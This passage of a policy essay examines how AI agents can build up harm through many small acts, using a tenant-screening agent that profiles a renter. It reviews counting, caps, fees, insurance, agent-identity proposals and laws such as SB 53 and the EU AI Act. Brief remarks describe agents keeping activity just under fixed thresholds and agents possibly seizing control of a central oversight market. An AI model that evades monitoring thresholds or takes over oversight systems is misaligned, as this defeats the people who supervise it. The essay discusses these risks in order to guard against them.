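Joined records can also reveal one client's business to another. If the agent stops on day 13 and tells a landlord who has received only 83 look-ups that it has reached the limit for this tenant, the landlord can work out that other landlords are considering her too. The company should give every client the same neutral explanation whenever research ends early.

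### Counting without keeping the content

The company can count to 250 without the 600 pages. When a landlord orders a check, software could use a secret key to turn the name and date of birth on the tenant's application into a code. The same details always give the same code, so look-ups for all three landlords would add to one count. The company would store only the code and 30 daily totals, and delete the oldest total each day. A thief without the key could not tell whose totals they were. The company could, so European data protection law would treat the totals as personal data, but they would show only how much research the company had done about her.

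Confusing one person with another does less harm when software keeps only a count for each person than when it keeps a file on them. If two people shared a name and a birthday, the software would combine their counts and might stop a legitimate check too early. TransUnion's careless matching of names, by contrast, put terrorist alerts in innocent people's files.

A bare count treats every page alike, however much the page reveals. A second count, of "off-purpose" pages, could help. Before closing each page, software would add one to this count if the page did not concern something a landlord needs to know. It would not record the page's subject, such as health or religion. If the limit were three such pages, the agent would stop at the third hint of the tenant's illness, before reaching the fourth. With ten hints scattered at random among the look-ups, the third would come on average at about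 the 164th look-up, on day 9.

This works only if the software recognises the hints. It would probably flag a page from a patients' support group, but it might classify the results of a charity run as a hobby.

Deleting the content also destroys evidence that the tenant may need in court. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the detailed logs, locked and separated by client, for a fixed period and to keep the counts for longer. If a count reached its limit or someone complained, the company would preserve the details about the person concerned and let a reviewer open them.

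### Recognising agents from outside

A company can combine only its own records, so counting by person would not have revealed the total if the landlords had hired three different companies. Researchers have proposed shared systems that would make agents easier to recognise across companies.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) sets out three measures: identifiers that show which agent is taking part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The logs are meant to help track the delayed and diffuse effects of an agent's actions. The paper also discusses the measures' implications for privacy and the concentration of power. These concerns apply strongly here, because a central body able to add up look-ups by every company would hold records on nearly everyone who rents.

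*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) develops the idea of identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. For example, an agent's internet phone calls might carry the identity of whoever controls it. The link does not have to be public. Binding would help with the tenant's messages, since an email provider could count them by company even if they came from many addresses. It would help less with the look-ups, because if the agent read ten pages on each of 60 websites, each site would see ten visits and have no record of the others.

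*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent only when somebody asks. Its example is a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately found unusual activity in one of its own tests, but nobody could connect the two until the investigations were brought together. The victim would instead send details of the interaction to the responsible vendor, which would find the session that caused it. This protects privacy better than making every agent always disclose its operator, but someone has to notice the agent first. The tenant could have the messages she received traced, but not the look-ups, because she never saw them.

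Deployers cannot yet adopt a complete system of this kind. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers the whole process by which people delegate authority to agents. NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026.

### What a court could expect of the company

The screening company needed none of this shared infrastructure because it held all the records itself. If the tenant sued for negligence, a court would probably weigh the cost of counting against the harm that counting might have prevented. Adding one to a total costs almost nothing, and much of the remaining expense is the time people spend on alerts.

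The company might reply that it followed industry practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of actions. Meeting such a standard would be evidence of care but would not rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most owners did not supply radios. A court could likewise find that careful logging was not enough if nobody counted the logged actions for each person.

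Sorting records by person is also not new in tenant screening. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people in the United States can ask a consumer reporting agency, a category that generally includes tenant-screening companies, who has obtained a report about them in the past year. To answer, the agency has to be able to find which clients obtained reports about that person.

Counting carries a legal risk for the company. If its log shows an alert on day 13 and another 350 look-ups afterwards, the tenant's lawyer can argue that the company knew and carried on. A company that never counted would have no such entry in its log, so courts should treat the failure to count as a possible breach in itself.

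## Writing regulation that limits the total and not only the single act

A court can rule that failing to keep count was a breach only after someone like the tenant has been harmed and has sued. A legislature could instead require the screening company to limit its total in advance, whether or not anyone complained. Regulators have already tried to control totals in environmental law, stock trading and social media, with mixed results. The newest American AI statutes mostly don't limit totals, because they define the worst harms as the result of a single incident.

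### When regulation works better than lawsuits

Shavell compares liability and regulation on four points: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses two of these points in a formula. A business that spends x on precautions has a probability p(x) of causing an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the best level of spending for society is the x that minimises x + p(x)h. But the business pays for the harm only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the business spends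 too little.

Suppose an excessive profile does $30,000 of harm and one victim in 50 sues. The screening company will then be only as careful as if the harm were $600. If it has profiled 10,000 people, the total harm is $300 million, and a company with assets of $2 million could pay each victim only $200 even if they all sued.

Regulation avoids both problems because the company must obey the rule whether or not anyone sues. But in the model the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each business is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for safe businesses and too lax for dangerous ones. Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability is generally best. The standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous businesses to take more care than it requires. If q or y is very small, though,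 liability adds nothing to regulation.

Victims of additive harm can at least sue. Someone who receives 40 messages knows about them and usually knows who sent them, although the claim may be too small to be worth bringing. With combined harm, the victim may never learn that a profile exists, so q is close to zero and the case for regulation is strong. But combined harm is also the hardest to write a rule for, because regulators know least about it and the number of pages an agent reads is a poor guide to what it can infer from them.

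When harm appears only in a pattern of decisions, a rejected applicant cannot detect it because they cannot see the other decisions, but a regulator can demand them. The defendants are often large enough to pay damages, so the main obstacle to suing is discovering the harm.

An extension of Shavell's model applies to harm that several companies cause together. In it, each company knows its own circumstances, but only the regulator knows another factor that affects the harm. If the landlords had hired three screening companies, each might have thought its 200 look-ups fairly harmless because it did not know about the other 400. A regulator with reports from all three would know about all 600 and would not make that mistake.

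Liability costs less to run than regulation when harm is rare, because courts do nothing until someone sues, whereas every regulated company pays to comply. This is a weak objection to a numerical limit, since software can count look-ups for almost nothing, but a stronger objection to a detailed yearly study of a company's decisions.

### Adding up small environmental harms

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. One more gas well in a valley may do little damage, so an agency that studied each well separately could approve hundreds without considering their combined effect. In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. The Council explained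 that cumulative impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

This definition gave agencies a very broad unit of assessment but set no limit on the total effects. The Act requires agencies only to study the effects, so an agency could conclude that a valley already had too many wells and still approve another. It was also unclear where the study should stop. The Council removed the definition in 2020, restored it in 2022, and rescinded all its regulations under the Act in 2025.

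In May 2025 the Supreme Court also made it harder to challenge a narrow review. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A federal board had approved the railway after a review that ran to more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court set the approval aside, partly because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. All eight participating justices disagreed with the appeals court. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer substantially to an agency's decision about how broad its review should be.

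An agency may still choose to consider cumulative effects, but opponents of a project will find it much harder to make the agency do so. The board had no authority over oil wells or refineries, and one can reasonably object to making one decision-maker study a total that others control. The screening company could not raise that objection, because it controlled all 600 look-ups.

European law is stricter about splitting projects. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered Irish rules that required an environmental assessment of peat extraction only on sites of at least 50 hectares. Machines had made small-scale digging much more intensive and bogs were disappearing, yet Ireland had not assessed any peat project. The Court held that a country could not set thresholds by size alone if developers could avoid them by splitting a project, or if many small projects could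 together do significant damage.

The fault lay in the threshold itself, so nobody had to prove that a peat company had divided its land to escape the rules. A prosecutor does have to prove that kind of intent when a customer splits bank deposits. By the same reasoning, a limit of 300 look-ups per client would be badly drafted even if no screening company took on extra clients to get around it. But the ruling did not specify the right threshold, and officials can still disagree about which neighbouring projects to include.

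### Trading software that has to switch itself off

Stock trading is a closer comparison to AI agents, because a program can send thousands of ordinary-looking orders before anyone notices a problem. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms to limit the number of messages their trading systems send to an exchange and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Firms must also count how often a trading strategy has run, and after a set number of repetitions the system must stop until a designated employee switches it back on.

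The firm chooses the number. This spares regulators from guessing what is normal for thousands of different strategies, but a careless firm can choose one that is far too high.

The software also has to enforce the limit. By 2012, US brokers with direct access to exchanges were required to have controls that blocked orders beyond preset financial limits. On August 1 of that year, a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital caused its system to send millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders. The company made some four million trades in about 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. Before the market opened, the system had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later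 fined Knight $12 million.

Counting orders works well when each order adds to the harm. It is less useful against a trader who manipulates a price with a few well-timed trades, so securities law has separate rules against manipulation. A regulator of AI agents would likewise need a count for the tenant's messages and a different test for her profile.

### Yearly risk assessments for large platforms

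The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Systemic risks include risks to children and to mental well-being. Platforms must take reasonable measures against the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

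In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos and liking posts, which they could exchange for rewards such as vouchers. The concern was that the rewards would keep people watching for hours, which a rule about individual videos would not have covered. The European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing risks such as addiction. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

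The Commission could act this quickly because it only had to show that an assessment was missing, not that anyone had become addicted. Cases about the quality of an assessment take longer. The Commission opened a wider investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay broke the Act. A platform writes its own assessment and has an interest in finding few problems, so officials may need a lot of evidence to contradict it.

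### Whether AI law covers harm that builds up

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish information about safety and report serious incidents. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk partly by the amount of harm "arising from a single incident". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Some of the definitions in the EU's AI Act allow for harm that develops over time.

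| Provision | Harm it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California, catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident" | Since January 2026 |
| New York, catastrophic risk | The same | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU, ban on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities | Significant harm, including harm "accumulated over time" | Since February 2025 |
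| EU, ban on social scoring | Unfair treatment after an evaluation "over a certain period of time" | Since February 2025 |
| EU, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The California bill once covered more than single incidents. The July 2025 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), referred to harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and set the threshold at 100 people. The final law lowered the threshold to 50 people and removed "scheme, or course of conduct".

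Suppose an AI agent, acting without human oversight, steals $100 million from each of 12 banks over a year. The July version would have let a regulator treat the thefts as one scheme worth $1.2 billion. Under the final version, the regulator would have to argue that a year of thefts was a single incident, and the developer could reply that lawmakers had considered broader wording and removed it. The narrower wording gives developers a clearer idea of what to plan for, but the total harm is just as large when it is spread across 12 thefts.

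Both states also exclude the risk from information that a model provides if that information is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another source. If an agent assembled instructions for a weapon from 50 published papers, the developer might argue that the exclusion applies because every fact was public. A regulator could answer that the finished instructions were not available anywhere in a similar form. The regulator's reading seems better because the exclusion refers to the form of the information and not only to its parts, but it raises the same dispute as the mosaic theory.

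The reporting duties depend on a developer being able to identify when something happened. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident after the developer discovers it, and the category includes some cases of deception or loss of control that fall short of a catastrophe. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. When harm is gradual, the reporting period may never begin if nobody has added up the acts.

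In 2027 California officials will begin publishing yearly totals of the incidents they have reviewed, and New York's reports start in 2028. These totals may reveal trends, but they will include only events serious enough to report individually. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. A developer could use these assessments to look for dangers that build up slowly, but the definition of catastrophic risk does not require it to look beyond single incidents.

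*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules under it. The office might explain what counts as a single incident, but it could not replace the statute's wording. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and victims cannot sue under the Act. The federal government may also try to block such state laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

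Neither state's law would help the tenant, whatever "incident" means, because both apply to developers of frontier models, not screening companies, and she suffered no serious injury or loss of property.

The EU's AI Act refers to accumulated harm most directly in recital 29, which explains the bans on AI systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. According to the recital, the relevant harms include those "that may be accumulated over time". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. The bans could cover a chatbot that gradually drives a vulnerable user into debt, but probably not the tenant's 40 messages, because polite reminders do not distort anyone's behaviour in the way the Act describes.

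The ban on social scoring might be more useful to her if she lived in the EU. It covers AI systems, whether used by governments or private companies, that evaluate people over time from their social behaviour or inferred characteristics, if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context. Her case would come close to this if a landlord rejected her because the agent had worked out her illness from a patients' support group. The company would reply that it had written a profile and never scored anybody. That reply would be weak if the profile ended in a recommendation, but a profile that only listed facts might fall outside the ban.

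The duties that would apply most naturally to deployers, such as monitoring and keeping logs, don't take effect for another year for most high-risk systems. A legislature that wanted to protect the tenant would therefore have to write new rules.

### A cap on the number of actions

The simplest rule would limit how many times a company could look up one person, counted across all its clients. A cap of 60 look-ups in 30 days would have stopped the agent at the end of day 3, when there was only about a 1% chance that it had found enough to infer her illness. A separate limit of seven messages in any seven days, like the one on debt collectors' calls, would have prevented at least five of the 40.

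A cap is easy to program and inspect. It also protects careful companies from less careful competitors. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, and so lose it customers to less safe agents. A screening company that voluntarily stopped at 60 might lose landlords to one that offered 600, but a cap would apply to both.

Caps work best for harm that adds up with each act, and are only a crude control on what a profile reveals. *Distributional AGI Safety* predicts that advanced agents will keep their activity just below any fixed threshold. It recommends hidden triggers that change over time, as in financial audits.

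Hidden triggers would be unfair as legal limits, because a company cannot obey a limit it isn't allowed to know. They make more sense as a way to choose which companies to inspect. Tax authorities publish tax rates but do not reveal exactly what will prompt an audit, and a regulator of screening companies could likewise publish its limits and keep its inspection triggers secret.

A cap on each company would also fail to control the total if the landlords hired three companies. Together the companies could make 180 look-ups, and if they pooled their findings, the chance of discovering her illness would rise from about 1% to about 35%. The US Clean Water Act addresses a similar problem. When a river is too polluted, the state must calculate how much of a pollutant the river can take each day and divide that amount among the sources. Doing the same for look-ups would require an official register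 of who was investigating whom, which many tenants would find worse than the look-ups.

### A fee for each action

A government could instead charge for each look-up or message. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests very small taxes on interactions between agents, because agents that can act for almost nothing may flood others with requests. The suggestion is modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions, and the paper acknowledges that such taxes have risks.

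The fee could start only after a free allowance. If the first 60 look-ups about a person were free and the rest cost 50 cents each, the company would have owed $270 for its research on the tenant. If three landlords had each paid $50 for that research, the company would have lost money by making all 600 look-ups. A landlord who badly wanted to know everything about her could still pay for it, which is the main difference from a cap.

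Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that a company has to pay a tax even if no victim sues, but the state must estimate the expected harm to set it. Under liability, the company pays for the harm that actually happened. Shavell would therefore use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for the lawsuits that nobody brings. This works reasonably well for messages, which each do a similar amount of harm. With secret profiles, hardly anyone sues, so the company would pay almost entirely through the tax, and a flat tax per page would charge as much for a page about rent as for one about an illness.

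A more precise fee would depend on what each action added. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives the example of a shared database in which repetitive entries make searching slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent that submitted information 95% identical to existing entries would pay a high fee, and one that contributed something new would pay little. For the tenant, the fee would have to be higher for new information, because a page that repeats known facts does her no further harm, while a new fact may complete a profile of her. But to calculate that fee, software would have to compare each page with everything already known about her, so it would have to keep the profile that the fee was meant to discourage.

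### A periodic review of totals

Periodic reviews suit pattern harm best because they cover many decisions at once. A regulator could require large screening companies to compare every year how thoroughly they investigated different groups of tenants and what happened to their applications. If the agent had investigated people with foreign names more thoroughly, a review could show this even though no single file did.

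It would come too late for the tenant, whose profile took only 30 days to build. But the company might discover that it had made hundreds of look-ups about thousands of other people and change its agent's instructions. A regulator could also require a review before a new agent was deployed, as the EU does for risky platform features. A trial on 50 invented applicants would have shown the company how much its agent tended to find out.

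The TikTok Lite case suggests that such a duty is easiest to enforce when a company skips the review. A bad review is harder to challenge, and American experience with environmental studies shows that a company could write thousands of pages and then change nothing. The rule would need to require action when a review found a serious problem, and require companies to keep the data needed to compare groups, such as applicants' ages.

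*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests letting licensed private auditors compete to certify that companies meet public safety goals. The regulator would then not have to examine every company itself. But auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient, so the regulator would need to repeat some of the audits and withdraw licences from auditors who missed obvious problems.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

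Insurance addresses the problem of companies that cannot pay. A law could require any company running agents that investigate people to insure against the harm they might do. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that insurers could then act as regulators, charging more for riskier agents and refusing to cover those without adequate controls. An insurer might have required the screening company to count look-ups per person before selling it a policy.

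However, insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay. If hardly anyone discovers the profiles and sues, a company that makes 600 look-ups is no more expensive to insure than one that makes 60. In Shavell's terms, insurance raises y but not q. It is therefore most useful for harms that people notice and can prove, such as persistent messages, or for pattern harm once someone has gathered the statistics for a class action. In the case of the tenant's profile, it would mainly ensure that she could collect damages if she won.

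The same paper proposes a bond that would not depend on a lawsuit. An agent would have to deposit money before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found its actions malicious or negligent. The money could go to the person harmed, which could help even someone who never finds out about the harm. But an overseer that checked each of the 600 look-ups separately would find nothing malicious or negligent and return the money. The bond would have to depend on a limit for the whole task, such as one on the number of look-ups or the kinds of facts in the finished profile.

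### A duty on whoever can see the whole

A legislature could also place the duty on the business best able to see the total and give that business some choice about how to control it. This follows from Shavell's point about information. In the tenant's case, that business is the screening company. A rule modelled on European trading law would require the company's software to stop after a set number of look-ups until a named employee restarted it.

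At 60 look-ups, the employee would see that the agent had finished checking her rent and income and was now reading parish newsletters. The employee would be judging the work as a whole, rather than approving each look-up in advance. This duty suits combined harm better than a bare cap because a person can consider what the pages reveal as well as how many there are. But it could fail as Knight's emails did if employees came to restart the agent out of habit.

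The duty is harder to assign when no business sees everything. Suppose one company's agent gathers facts about the tenant, a second company's matches them to her name, and a third company's writes the profile. *Distributional AGI Safety* is mainly about such groups of agents, which may be able to do things that no member can do alone. It proposes that agents trade with one another inside controlled markets, where each has a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. The market's operator would watch for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions. It might first slow down particular agents or make their transactions more expensive, and in an emergency it could pause all non-essential activity until someone worked out what was happening.

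An operator could notice three agents exchanging information about the same woman, even if none of their owners knew. But this would work only if the agents did their business inside the market, and nothing would stop them from reading public websites outside it. The paper also warns that powerful interests, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central system.
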